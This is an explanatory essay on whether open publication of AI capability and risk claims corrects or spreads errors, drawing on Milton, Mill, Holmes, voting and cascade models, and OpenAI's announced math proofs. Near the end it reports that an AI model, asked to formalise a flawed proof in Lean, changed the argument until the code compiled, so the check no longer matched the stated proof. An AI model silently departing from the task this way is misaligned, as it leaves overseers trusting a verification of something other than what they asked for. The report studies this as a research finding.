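# Whether open publication about AI capability and risk corrects false beliefs or spreads them

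## What open publication is, and what it means to correct an error

Open publication in artificial intelligence (AI) means giving people outside an organisation access to its claims about an AI system, the evidence for those claims or the system itself. The degree of openness varies, from posting a few sentences on a company website to putting a complete working model online for anyone to copy. Many people who favour openness expect outside scrutiny to expose mistakes about what AI can do and how dangerous it is. This expectation rests on the marketplace-of-ideas assumption, which holds that true ideas tend to win belief over false ones when they compete in free public discussion. Philosophers defended this assumption on general grounds long before it could be applied to AI.

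In *VET*, a framework for sorting opinions about AI, Morris (2026) writes that American news and social media present caricatures that exaggerate or downplay the technology's abilities, benefits and risks. Publication can correct such mistakes, but many of them also first reach the public through publication.

### Models, weights, benchmarks, harnesses and system cards

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Most of its behaviour comes from training rather than from code its developers write by hand. In training, an automatic procedure runs the program on vast numbers of examples and gradually adjusts the numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who has the weights, the code to run them and enough computing power can use the model without the developer's help or permission.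 An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. People often call such models "open source", but most are released without their training code and data, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey that over 100 experts helped to prepare.

Researchers usually measure a model by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A language model on its own only produces text. To fix a bug, it needs other software to open files, run the commands it writes and return the results. This software is called the harness (some writers say "scaffold"). *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) describes it as the part that provides tools, manages the text the model works from and determines when the run ends.

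The same model can score differently in different harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, the harness that its developer Anthropic sells. That gap is more than twice the two to four points that, according to the paper, researchers report as meaningful advances. Other measurements make the harness look less important. Vats and Golev found gaps of 0 to 8 points between harnesses on the same model, and only the largest was clearly distinguishable from chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), eight of twelve such gaps on the larger of two task sets were 5 points or less. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared models and harnesses across many benchmarks and found that changing the model moved scores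 over a range 5.2 times as wide as changing the harness did. Changing the harness will therefore seldom make a weak model look strong, but it can easily reverse the order of two models a few points apart.

A system card is a report on a model's tests, abilities and risks that the developer publishes with the model. OpenAI and Anthropic issue system cards, and *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) counts Microsoft's "transparency notes" as a functional equivalent. The developer writes the card and so decides what goes into it.

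### The degrees of openness

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to an AI system, from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale of seven. Both scales grade access to the model and its parts, but an outsider who wants to test a claim also relies on documents. With documents included, the usual forms of publication are, roughly from least to most checkable, an announcement, a paper, a system card, test data and code, paid access, and downloadable weights. Developers do not have to follow this order. They can release or withhold code, data and weights separately (OECD, *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*), and some release weights with hardly any documentation.

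An announcement gives outsiders the claim and perhaps a few examples of the system's work. Anyone with the right training can check an example that stands on its own, such as a mathematical proof, but outsiders can't tell how many failures the developer discarded to get it. Solaiman describes image generators whose developers kept them closed and showed only pictures of animals or human silhouettes. Readers could learn little from these pictures about the systems' general ability or biases.

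A paper also describes the method, so readers can ask whether the comparison was fair, the sample was large enough and the conclusion follows from the figures. A well-funded group may also try to build something similar. Readers still have to trust the figures themselves. A system card covers more than most papers because it deals with risks as well as abilities, and readers can compare it with the developer's earlier cards and notice when a test has disappeared. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about AI rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings, and system cards have the same limit.

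An outsider who has the test data and code can read the questions, look for mistakes in the answer key, repeat the scoring and run the same test on other models. To confirm the developer's own result, they also need the model. But if the published questions end up in the training data of later models, those models score higher without being more capable, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call data contamination.

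Paid access lets outsiders put their own questions to the model through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, treats this as the least access an auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. But customers cannot see how the replies are produced, and Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe two resulting problems. First, the developer may change the model without changing its name. When researchers tested whether two of OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could recognise prime numbers, the results for the March 2023 and June 2023 versions differed by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those versions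 of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat that part of the test. Second, hidden instructions, filters and web search may all shape the reply, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a good or bad result is due to the model itself. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a commercial product's safeguards can also hide the most that the underlying model could do.

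Downloadable weights remove most of these obstacles. The outsider holds a fixed copy, chooses the harness, can train the model further to find out what its safeguards conceal, and can examine its internal workings. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list as one benefit that researchers can check a developer's claims against what the model does. They also concede that nobody can repeat the training without the data and the training code. Outsiders also need money for hardware, since the largest models will not run on ordinary computers. The developer cannot take the weights back, and that risk affects whether to release them, regardless of what outsiders may learn.

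### Four kinds of error

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do. A risk claim is a statement about how likely or how severe a harm from AI is. Either can go wrong by saying too much or too little, which makes four kinds of error. Take an invented model that finds and repairs faults in hospital software:

- Overstated capability: the developer announces that the model repairs nine faults in ten. The true figure is four in ten, because many of the test faults had appeared in its training data along with their repairs.
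- Understated capability: a university group reports that the model cannot repair any program longer than fifty lines. The group's harness had cut every file off at line fifty.
- Overstated risk: a newspaper warns that the model enables beginners to break into hospital networks. Beginners with an ordinary search engine get in just as often.
- Understated risk: the system card describes the model as little use to intruders. The testers had spent two days on the question and had left the safeguards on, and a patient intruder can remove them.

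Risk claims need more support than capability claims, because harm also depends on who wants to cause it, what stands in their way and what they could have done without the model. The newspaper in the example may have been right about everything the model can do, but it was wrong about uplift, the difference between how well people do a task with AI help and without it. The two kinds of claim can also err in opposite directions at once, because a company selling a product has a motive to overstate the product's capabilities and understate its danger.

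The four errors also differ in how hard they are to catch. A single success refutes the claim that a model cannot do something, and Michaelov and colleagues accept that even a closed model is enough for this kind of existence proof. Showing that a model succeeds four times in ten, when its maker claims nine, takes many trials on a model that doesn't change. Paid access is therefore better suited to showing that a model can do something than to measuring how often it succeeds, although safeguards can interfere with both. For dangerous abilities, Charnock and colleagues distinguish false negatives, where testers miss a real danger, from false positives, where they overestimate the danger. They expect more access and more time to reduce both.

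### Detection, retraction and uptake

A correction has three stages. In detection, someone shows that a claim is wrong. In retraction, the source of the claim withdraws or amends it. In uptake, the people who believed it change their minds.

Suppose that an outside programmer finds the repaired faults in the hospital model's training data, and the developer issues a new system card with the figure of four in ten. Detection and retraction have both succeeded. But a hospital manager who read "nine in ten" in a trade magazine has no reason to visit the developer's website, where the new card is posted. The old figure has also been copied into a purchasing plan that names no source, so a colleague who checks the plan will not find the correction either. If the hospital has already signed a contract, the manager has some reason not to look for one. Another manager hears only that the developer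 "withdrew its results" and makes the opposite error, concluding that the model cannot repair anything. Full uptake means adopting the belief that the remaining evidence supports, which here is four in ten.

One stage can also happen without another. A developer may find its own mistake and withdraw the claim before any outsider notices, and readers may stop believing a claim that its source never withdraws.

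Of the three stages, openness helps detection most. Letting more people examine more material makes them more likely to find an error, though Bengio and colleagues note that it does not guarantee this. Retraction depends mainly on the honesty and interests of the source. Uptake depends on what the audience reads and has reason to care about, and giving a thousand researchers a copy of the weights does not by itself get a correction to the hospital manager. An example of outsiders finding an error is therefore evidence only that openness helps with detection.

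### The fair comparison

To judge open publication, we have to compare the errors it spreads with what people would have believed had the developer kept its evidence to itself. Published errors are easy to collect, but a list of them covers only half of that comparison. Developers with closed models still make public claims about them, in advertising and in answers to journalists. Secrecy also doesn't ensure that what a developer knows privately is sound, because outside checks are limited. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rest on public information and public products, and that when a developer does let assessors see more, it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Assessors may also have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than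 a week to evaluate the model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose a developer publishes a false claim with the data behind it, and a million people believe it. Outsiders find the mistake, the developer retracts the claim, and half of the believers hear of the retraction and change their minds, which leaves 500,000 people misled. If the developer had announced the claim but kept the data private, perhaps only 700,000 people would have believed it, but all of them would still believe it because nobody could have found the mistake. Openness falls short of perfect knowledge here, but it leaves 200,000 fewer people misled than the likely alternative. If the correction had reached only one believer in ten, 900,000 people would remain misled, more than under secrecy. The result depends on uptake, meaning how many believers hear the correction and accept it, which is the stage that openness influences least.

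The number of people misled is a crude measure. If the developer had said nothing, only a few hundred of its own staff would have been misled, but those staff decide whether the model is safe to sell.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar comparison for the dangers of open-weight models. They use the term "marginal risk" for how much a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose to society. Brundage and colleagues propose an option between full publication and secrecy, in which independent auditors would see confidential material under secure conditions and publish their conclusions.

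Anyone who meets a published claim about AI can put five questions to it, which follow the claim from its release onwards:

1. Who can check it, and with what: a finished proof, a test score, paid access or the weights?
2. What did the publisher leave out, and does the reported score measure what the claim says it does?
3. If someone has found an error, did the correction reach the people who believed the claim?
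4. Is the evidence still current, or does it describe models that newer ones have since overtaken?
5. Where people still disagree after all this, can further debate settle the matter?

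## The argument that open debate favours truth, and the conditions it needs

### Milton on licensing

In 1643 the English Parliament required printers to get an official licenser's approval before publishing anything. The poet Milton urged Parliament to withdraw the order in *Areopagitica* (1644). His question "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" became the classic statement of the marketplace-of-ideas assumption.

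The question is rhetorical, and he gives no evidence for the answer he expects. His confidence is religious, since he ranks truth second only to God in strength. His practical arguments are more useful to readers who don't share this belief. He argues that learned men are the first to read new books and often the first to adopt their errors, so the licensers, who are learned themselves, would have to be infallible to be trusted. He adds that licensing fails at its purpose, because a paper attacking Parliament was still coming out every week, and that false information reaches rulers more easily when only a few people control the presses.

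None of these arguments depends on truth winning every contest, and another of Milton's points counts against his famous line. He warns that a new truth often looks less plausible at first than many errors do, so a licenser is especially likely to ban it. But ordinary readers get the same first impression, and if it misleads the licenser, it will mislead many of them too. Truth can then win only if the contest continues after that impression has faded.

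He also refused to tolerate Catholicism, and he was content for the authorities to burn unregistered books that proved mischievous or libellous. He was mainly attacking control before publication.

### Mill's four grounds

Two centuries later, the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave four grounds for free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859). First, an opinion that the authorities silence may be true, and anyone who denies this is claiming to be infallible. Second, a false opinion often contains part of the truth that the prevailing opinion lacks. Third, people who never hear a true opinion contested hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the reasons for it. Fourth, they gradually stop understanding what the opinion means.

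Only the first two grounds are about replacing false beliefs with true ones. The other two would hold even if debate never changed anyone's mind. For example, a company that has to defend its risk estimates in public will probably understand them better, even if its critics find no mistake. Someone could accept that benefit and still doubt that publication corrects many errors.

Mill considers the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so the first ground gives them no reason not to ban opinions they judge to be false and harmful. He replies that relying on an opinion because nobody has refuted it, although everyone has had the chance, is different from assuming its truth in order to stop people from refuting it. Only the first gives a fallible person good reason for confidence. His example is Newton's physics, which he says people could not trust so fully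 if nobody were allowed to question it. Physicists did question it, and early in the twentieth century Einstein showed where it fails.

Mill makes this argument even though he thinks ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a matter that is not self-evident. He attributes the progress of human opinion to people's ability to correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. They need discussion as well as experience because few facts are clear without someone to interpret them. Facts and arguments can change people's minds only if people encounter them.

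Mill also rejects the idea that truth always defeats persecution, calling it one of the "pleasant falsehoods which men repeat after one another till they pass into commonplaces". The Reformation, he says, broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He thinks truth's only advantage is that later generations can rediscover it, until it reappears at a time when nobody manages to suppress it. This may take centuries, which is too long to help someone who must decide next month whether an AI system is safe to sell.

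Even without persecution, Mill does not expect debate to convert the debaters. Free discussion often makes partisans more stubborn, because they reject a truth more fiercely when an opponent proclaims it. Calmer bystanders benefit, provided they hear each side from people who believe it and argue it as well as they can. To find out whether a public argument about AI is correcting false beliefs, we should therefore look at the undecided audience rather than the people arguing.

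Bystanders can't judge well if one side's evidence is missing. Mill thinks the quiet suppression of half the truth is worse than a violent conflict between its parts. He counts suppressing facts among the most serious offences in debate, but adds that people do it all the time in good faith, so the law can do little about it. He exempts mathematics from the need to hear both sides, because all the argument is on one side and a student can learn the grounds of a theorem without hearing anyone deny it. Open debate is therefore much less important for checking a published proof than for checking an estimate of risk.

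### Holmes and the market

The comparison with a market came from an American judge. In 1918 Jacob Abrams and several others distributed leaflets attacking the decision to send American troops to Russia, and a court sentenced them to twenty years in prison. According to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Introduction to Justice Holmes' Dissenting Opinion on the Abrams v. United States*, the government could not prove that the leaflets had hindered the military, but seven Supreme Court justices upheld the convictions.

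Holmes argued in his *Abrams v. United States* dissent (1919) that people who remember how many firmly held beliefs time has overturned will come to prefer "free trade in ideas". He wrote that the best test of truth is a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". Ingber, in *The Marketplace of Ideas* (1984), credits him with bringing the concept into American law. The phrase "market place of ideas" came later, in a 1953 opinion by Justice William O. Douglas.

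Holmes's own change of mind is a small example of correction by discussion. Earlier in 1919 he had announced the legal test that a unanimous Court used to uphold a socialist leader's conviction for urging resistance to the draft. Legal scholars objected, and one of them, Zechariah Chafee of Harvard, met him and, according to the American Institute in Taiwan, convinced him that restricting speech would harm the country more than unpopular doctrines did. Chafee was an able critic with a reason to object, and he spoke directly to the person who held the view.

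It is unclear what Holmes meant by a test. If acceptance makes an idea true, the marketplace of ideas can never be wrong, and the assumption that it favours truth is empty. If acceptance is only evidence of truth, the assumption is a factual claim about how people form beliefs, and it could be false. Schauer's *Facts and the First Amendment* treats it as a factual claim and finds little evidence for it.

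Some defenders of free speech no longer rely on the argument that open debate favours truth. An essay published by FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, concedes that the flat-Earth theory survives overwhelming evidence against it. The essay's main reason for valuing free speech is that it lets us find out what other people really think. This may be a good reason to protect speech, but learning that someone holds a false belief does not correct it.

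Holmes would still have allowed the government to restrict speech in an emergency that makes it "immediately dangerous to leave the correction of evil counsels to time". He assumed that correction is slow and that the country can usually wait for it safely.

### Whether a market supplies truth

The main objection comes from taking the comparison with a market literally. In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), Goldman and Cox examine the thesis that people will hold more true beliefs in total if market forces alone regulate speech. They conclude that the thesis fails once we are clear about what competitive markets maximise.

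In economic theory, a perfectly competitive market is efficient in the sense that nobody can get more of what they want without someone else getting less. The theory takes people's wants as given, so competition will supply exciting or reassuring reports as efficiently as accurate ones if that is what people want.

Suppose seventy out of a hundred newspaper readers would rather read that a new AI model can break into any bank, and the other thirty would prefer a duller, accurate account of what it can do. Competing newspapers will print both stories, and each reader will get the one they prefer. By the economist's standard, the market has worked perfectly, even though seventy readers now have a false belief.

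Readers who want the truth may still not get it because, as Goldman and Cox point out, people who buy information do not know in advance what they will be told, and may be unable to judge whether it is true once they have it. Someone who buys a bad used car usually finds out when it breaks down, but someone who reads a false claim about bank security may never find out, and so has no reason to switch to a better newspaper.

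*The Worst Test of Truth* notes that laws on mail fraud and the sale of company shares regulate information more strictly than the law does elsewhere, on the assumption that markets are particularly bad at identifying the truth. Goldman and Cox end their article by comparing the free market in speech with a system in which two sides argue against each other, as they do in court. American federal judges may keep relevant evidence from a jury if it is much more likely to mislead than to inform. Courts also choose jurors to hear both sides and reach a verdict, and the open market in ideas has no equivalent.

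The objection shows that competition alone does not guarantee truth, but competition can favour truth where customers want it and can check it. A programmer who buys an AI coding tool finds out within weeks whether it works, and stops paying if it doesn't. This discourages companies from exaggerating what their products can do. Companies have much less reason to avoid understating a risk, because the harm may fall on people who aren't their customers and may not show for years. We should therefore expect markets to correct exaggerated claims about everyday usefulness better than understated dangers.

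### The comparison with a censor

Defenders of openness can accept all this and reply that the alternative is worse. The economist Coase (1974) describes a common view that governments should regulate goods but not ideas. People who hold it think consumers choose goods badly and the government is competent to help them, yet the same consumers also choose among ideas. As Stone quotes him, Coase wrote that American free-speech doctrine combines an extreme faith in competitive markets with "a profound distrust of government regulation". Goldman and Cox's objection weakens the case for faith in markets but not for distrust of government, which they partly share because the state often has an interest in the outcome and may be a poor judge of truth.

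Censors make mistakes like everyone else, but theirs are harder to correct. If a censor allows a false claim and bans replies to it, nobody can publish a refutation. A ban on a true claim also keeps readers from seeing the evidence that the ban was a mistake. In open debate, critics can find a false claim and attack it.

An invented case shows how much this difference can matter. Suppose that a hundred claims are in dispute, half of them true and half false, and that a censor judges each one correctly 90% of the time. The censor approves 5 false claims and bans 5 true ones, and these ten mistakes last because nobody may argue with the censor's decisions. In a neighbouring country without a censor, people at first believe all hundred claims and are wrong about fifty. If critics there refute half of the remaining false claims every year, and never discredit a true one, 25 remain after one year,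 about 12 after two and about 6 after three. Open debate starts with many more mistakes than the censor makes, but has fewer by the end of the third year. If critics refute only a tenth of the remaining false claims each year, this takes sixteen years. The comparative reply therefore works only if critics are fairly quick or the audience can wait.

The reply also fits some kinds of AI publication better than others. Milton and Mill were writing against authorities who silenced other people. A developer that keeps its own test results private silences nobody, and it may have commercial or safety reasons that involve no claim to infallibility. But outsiders then cannot correct any mistakes in those results, so the argument from human error still applies. The comparative case is stronger for publishing claims and evidence than for publishing weights, because a developer cannot take released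 weights back.

### Eleven independent judges

Another reason to expect openness to work is that a large audience may judge better than any of its members. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem to this effect in 1785. The theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, that each judge is more likely than not to choose the right one, and that the judges err independently. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the number of judges grows.

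If three judges are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The chance that one particular pair is right and the third judge is wrong is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. There are three such pairs, so the chance that exactly two judges are right is 3 × 0.144 = 0.432. A majority is therefore right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, or about 65%.

A majority of eleven judges is right when at least six are right. For each number of right answers from six to eleven, we multiply the number of ways to choose the judges who are right by the probability of each way. For six right answers, that probability is 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁵.

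| Judges who are right | Ways to choose them | Probability of each way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 462 | 0.000478 | 22.07% |
| 7 | 330 | 0.000717 | 23.65% |
| 8 | 165 | 0.001075 | 17.74% |
| 9 | 55 | 0.001612 | 8.87% |
| 10 | 11 | 0.002419 | 2.66% |
| 11 | 1 | 0.003628 | 0.36% |

The last column adds up to about 75%. With 101 judges of the same quality, the figure is about 98%.

The theorem also implies that a majority vote can be less reliable than a single judge. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further. Judges could easily be this unreliable on a technical question where most people share a misleading first impression.

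The result also depends heavily on the judges being independent. If ten of the eleven judges copy the first, the majority is right only as often as that one judge, 60% of the time. If eleven journalists report on an AI model but rely on only three separate tests, with four following the first test, four the second and three the third, any two of these groups make a majority. The eleven articles are together only as reliable as three judges, about 65%. Eleven laboratories that run one benchmark with a faulty answer key also lack independence, because the fault will push all their results in the same direction even if they work separately and honestly.

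Judges can exchange evidence and point out one another's mistakes, as Mill hoped they would, and still be independent. Their independence is at risk when they adopt one another's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

### How a crowd can copy a mistake

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in 1992 how this can happen even when everyone is honest and reasons correctly. They called it an information cascade, a run of people who each have good reason to follow those before them and ignore their own information.

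Suppose hospital managers decide one after another whether to believe a developer's claim about a model. The claim is initially as likely to be true as false. Each manager runs a small private trial, which gives the right answer 60% of the time. Each also sees what earlier managers decided, but not their trial results. A manager whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first manager has only one trial to go on, and so decides correctly with probability 0.6.

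The second manager can work out the first one's trial result from the decision. If the second trial agrees with it, the second manager makes the same decision. If the two trials conflict, the evidence is tied and the manager tosses a coin. After a correct first decision, the second is therefore also correct with probability 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. After a wrong first decision, the second is also wrong with probability 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7. This gives three possible outcomes for the first pair:

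- Both are right: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.
- Both are wrong: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.
- They disagree: 1 − 0.48 − 0.28 = 0.24.

If the first two managers agree, the third should follow them whatever the result of the third trial. Two matching decisions are 0.48 ÷ 0.28 = 1.71 times as likely to be right as wrong, while a single trial is only 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely. Because the third manager would have made this decision anyway, the fourth learns nothing new from it. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also follows the first two, as does every later manager.

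If the first two disagree, the second manager's trial must have contradicted the first, so the two results cancel out and the third manager starts afresh. Let *w* be the probability that the managers end up in a wrong cascade. Either the first pair starts one, with probability 0.28, or the pair disagrees, with probability 0.24, and the next manager faces the original situation again:

*w* = 0.28 + 0.24*w*, so *w* = 0.28 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.37.

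The managers therefore settle on the right answer about 63% of the time, which is barely better than a single manager working alone, however many managers there are. If eleven managers had published their trial results and gone with the majority, they would have been right about 75% of the time.

Publishing evidence can also break a cascade that has already begun. Suppose the first two managers wrongly accept the claim and everyone copies them. However many managers follow, the evidence in favour weighs only 1.71, little more than the 1.5 of a single trial. An outside laboratory then publishes a trial that contradicts the claim and is no more reliable than the managers' own. If the next manager's private trial also contradicts the claim, the two results together weigh 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 against it, and the manager rejects it. If the private trial supports the claim, the manager still accepts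 it. Decisions therefore depend once again on what the managers have found.

Both models leave out a lot. Real questions often have more than two answers, and people seldom know exactly how reliable they are. People who trust their own experience more than the calculation justifies would start fewer cascades. No one in either model lies or hides a result. Even so, the models show that the kind of publication matters. Releasing test results gives the public more evidence to judge by, while a series of announcements gives it other people's conclusions to copy.

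### Five conditions

Taken together, the arguments and calculations suggest that open publication is likely to correct an error when five conditions hold.

1. Outsiders can check the claim. They need the evidence as well as the conclusion, and they need to reach their own judgement before they see which way everyone else is going. An invitation to refute a claim means little when nobody outside the company can run the test.

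2. The publisher has not selected the evidence. Suppose that a developer runs eleven trials, of which five support its claim and six contradict it. If it publishes only the five, outsiders can verify every figure and still come to the wrong conclusion. Economists have modelled when an audience can see through such silence, and the answer depends partly on whether the audience knows that the other trials exist.

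3. Able critics have a motive to look. A month spent finding somebody else's mistake benefits everyone who relied on the claim, but the critic bears the whole cost. Rivalry, professional reputation or payment can make up for this, although each may also bias the search. A competitor will look for exaggerated abilities in a rival's model and has little reason to look for understated ones. Errors that suit everyone qualified to find them can last a long time.

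4. The correction reaches the people who believed the error. Goldman and Cox cite a study of physics journals in which published notices of error did little to stop the original mistakes from spreading. Physicists are expert readers with every reason to want accurate results, so we should expect less from a general audience.

5. The answer comes in time. It has to arrive before people act on the claim in ways they can't reverse. In AI it should also arrive while the model is still in use, because a perfect correction of a claim about last year's model may be of interest only to historians.

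If any one of these conditions fails, the error can persist. If each condition held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

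## Judging whether outsiders can check a claim: announced mathematical proofs

Outsiders should find a mathematical proof easier to check than almost any other claim about AI, because they can check a finished proof without knowing how many failed attempts the developer discarded. If outsiders have trouble checking even proofs, they will probably have more trouble with test scores and risk estimates.

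OpenAI made three claims about famous problems between October 2025 and October 2026. It gave outsiders a social media post for one claim and a paper with computer code for another. For the last, it gave them a press release, while five physicists examined the proof in private.

### Ten problems that others had already solved

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public online list of the hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company's model GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) quotes Bloom's reply that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". When Bloom marks a problem as open, he means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil's post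 soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

The mistake was found and retracted quickly, although OpenAI had published almost nothing. Bloom's list and the papers were public, so nobody needed access to the model to see what had happened. Bloom knew what "open" meant on his own website and had an obvious interest in correcting a claim about it. OpenAI's competitors were also paying attention. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked it. The mistake also took only a sentence or two to explain. If OpenAI had claimed ten solutions to problems from a private list, outsiders would have had no way to look for earlier papers, and the claim might have gone uncorrected for months.

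The wording contributed to the error because to "find a solution" can mean either to work one out or to look one up. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck used the phrase even though he knew what GPT-5 had contributed.

GPT-5's search was still useful, since papers on an old problem are often scattered and use different terms for the same thing. Bloom himself praised its ability to search them. But it would have been the opposite error to conclude from the embarrassment that language models could not do new mathematics. In December 2025 the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem in algebraic geometry without human help. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reports that he labelled every paragraph as human or AI-written and linked to the prompts and transcripts, so readers could check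 who had done what as well as whether the proof worked. To avoid the problem of old papers, other mathematicians set a test, First Proof, on questions they had held back from publication. OpenAI claimed to have solved six of its ten problems, according to a research roundup by Anthropic (2026).

### What Lean checks

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a far larger result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about ninety years mathematicians had been unable to say whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that the equations give the fluid an infinite speed somewhere after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private American foundation, made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for the solution to each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes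 Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that blow-up can happen.

For part of the day on which OpenAI announced that it had solved Navier-Stokes, outsiders had no proof from the company to check. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, Stan (2026) reported that the company had described its result on a call with journalists, while two mathematicians working on related problems had already posted computer-checkable proofs of their own. OpenAI's announcement, dated the same day, links to a paper and a computer-checkable version.

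The paper is 166 pages long, and experts found it very hard to follow. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said it was "not written for humans", according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Yet within two weeks he reported a consensus among mathematicians that the result was correct, based mainly on the other document, which was written in Lean.

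Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. Papers for human readers skip steps that an expert can fill in, but a Lean author has to supply them all. A program then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, and the code "compiles" if every step passes. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step or add an assumption as a new axiom, but anyone can search the code for both. Outsiders can therefore check a proof without trusting its author or understanding it, which is a great advantage when a company produced the result with around 10,000 AI agents and an unreleased model.

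People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one the author claims to have proved. Suppose someone announces a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the code mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The theorem is then trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. The code compiles, but it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture. To catch the mistake, a reader only needs to study the definitions and the statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof. This still takes an expert if the theorem is about fluids or quantum fields.

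Certification in Lean gives very strong assurance that a proof is correct, provided the statement being proved is the right one. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, wrote that it "all but guarantees" correctness.

### Two arguments for one theorem

In October, *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that an AI system can change the argument of a written proof when translating it into Lean. The Lean code therefore does not by itself confirm the paper, though many readers took it as confirmation.

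They demonstrate the problem with school algebra. Their example is the true claim that the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof, factorising the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asserting that neither factor is negative. This factorisation is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. The right factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), a square multiplied by a number that cannot be negative in the range. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write their argument as a Lean proof. It returned code with the right factorisation, and the code compiled. A reader who saw only the bad proof and a report that Lean had accepted it would have trusted a wrong argument.

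The model revised its code until Lean accepted it, as such systems normally have to. Lean tests only whether the code proves the theorem. If the written argument contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from that argument.

Bastounis and colleagues also found differences between the Navier–Stokes code and the paper. One concerns Lemma 8.6, an intermediate result about the solution of a simpler equation that contains a known function *F*. A function's derivatives measure how fast it changes, how fast that rate changes, and so on. According to the paper, a bound on the derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 4 is enough to bound those of the solution up to order *m*. The corresponding theorems in the code require a bound up to order *m* + 5. Because they require more, they are weaker than the lemma and do not establish it as stated in the paper.

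The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both arguments break *F* up into waves whose contributions must have a finite total. For a wave of frequency |*k*|, taking *m* derivatives of the solution multiplies the contribution by up to about |*k*|ᵐ, and solving the equation can multiply it by |*k*| once more. A bound on *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* divides the contribution by about |*k*|ᵐ⁺⁴, which leaves 1/|*k*|³. A bound on *m* + 5 derivatives leaves 1/|*k*|⁴. The waves here vary in two dimensions, where any power above 2 gives a finite total, so both methods work and the mismatch is no reason to think the lemma false. Lean has checked a different lemma, which was enough to prove the same theorem.

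The other mismatch is larger. In a later step, the paper bounds the effect of the fluid's pressure using one measure of the velocity. The code's bound also depends on how steeply the velocity changes, and it does not use a published theorem that the paper relies on. The paper describes the two bounds as hard to compare.

They say they make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct, and conclude that it needs the same peer review as any other proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI has replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, outsiders have one proof that Lean has checked and another that they must check themselves. A mathematician who needs the four-derivative version of Lemma 8.6 for another problem, for example, cannot rely on the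 Lean code for it.

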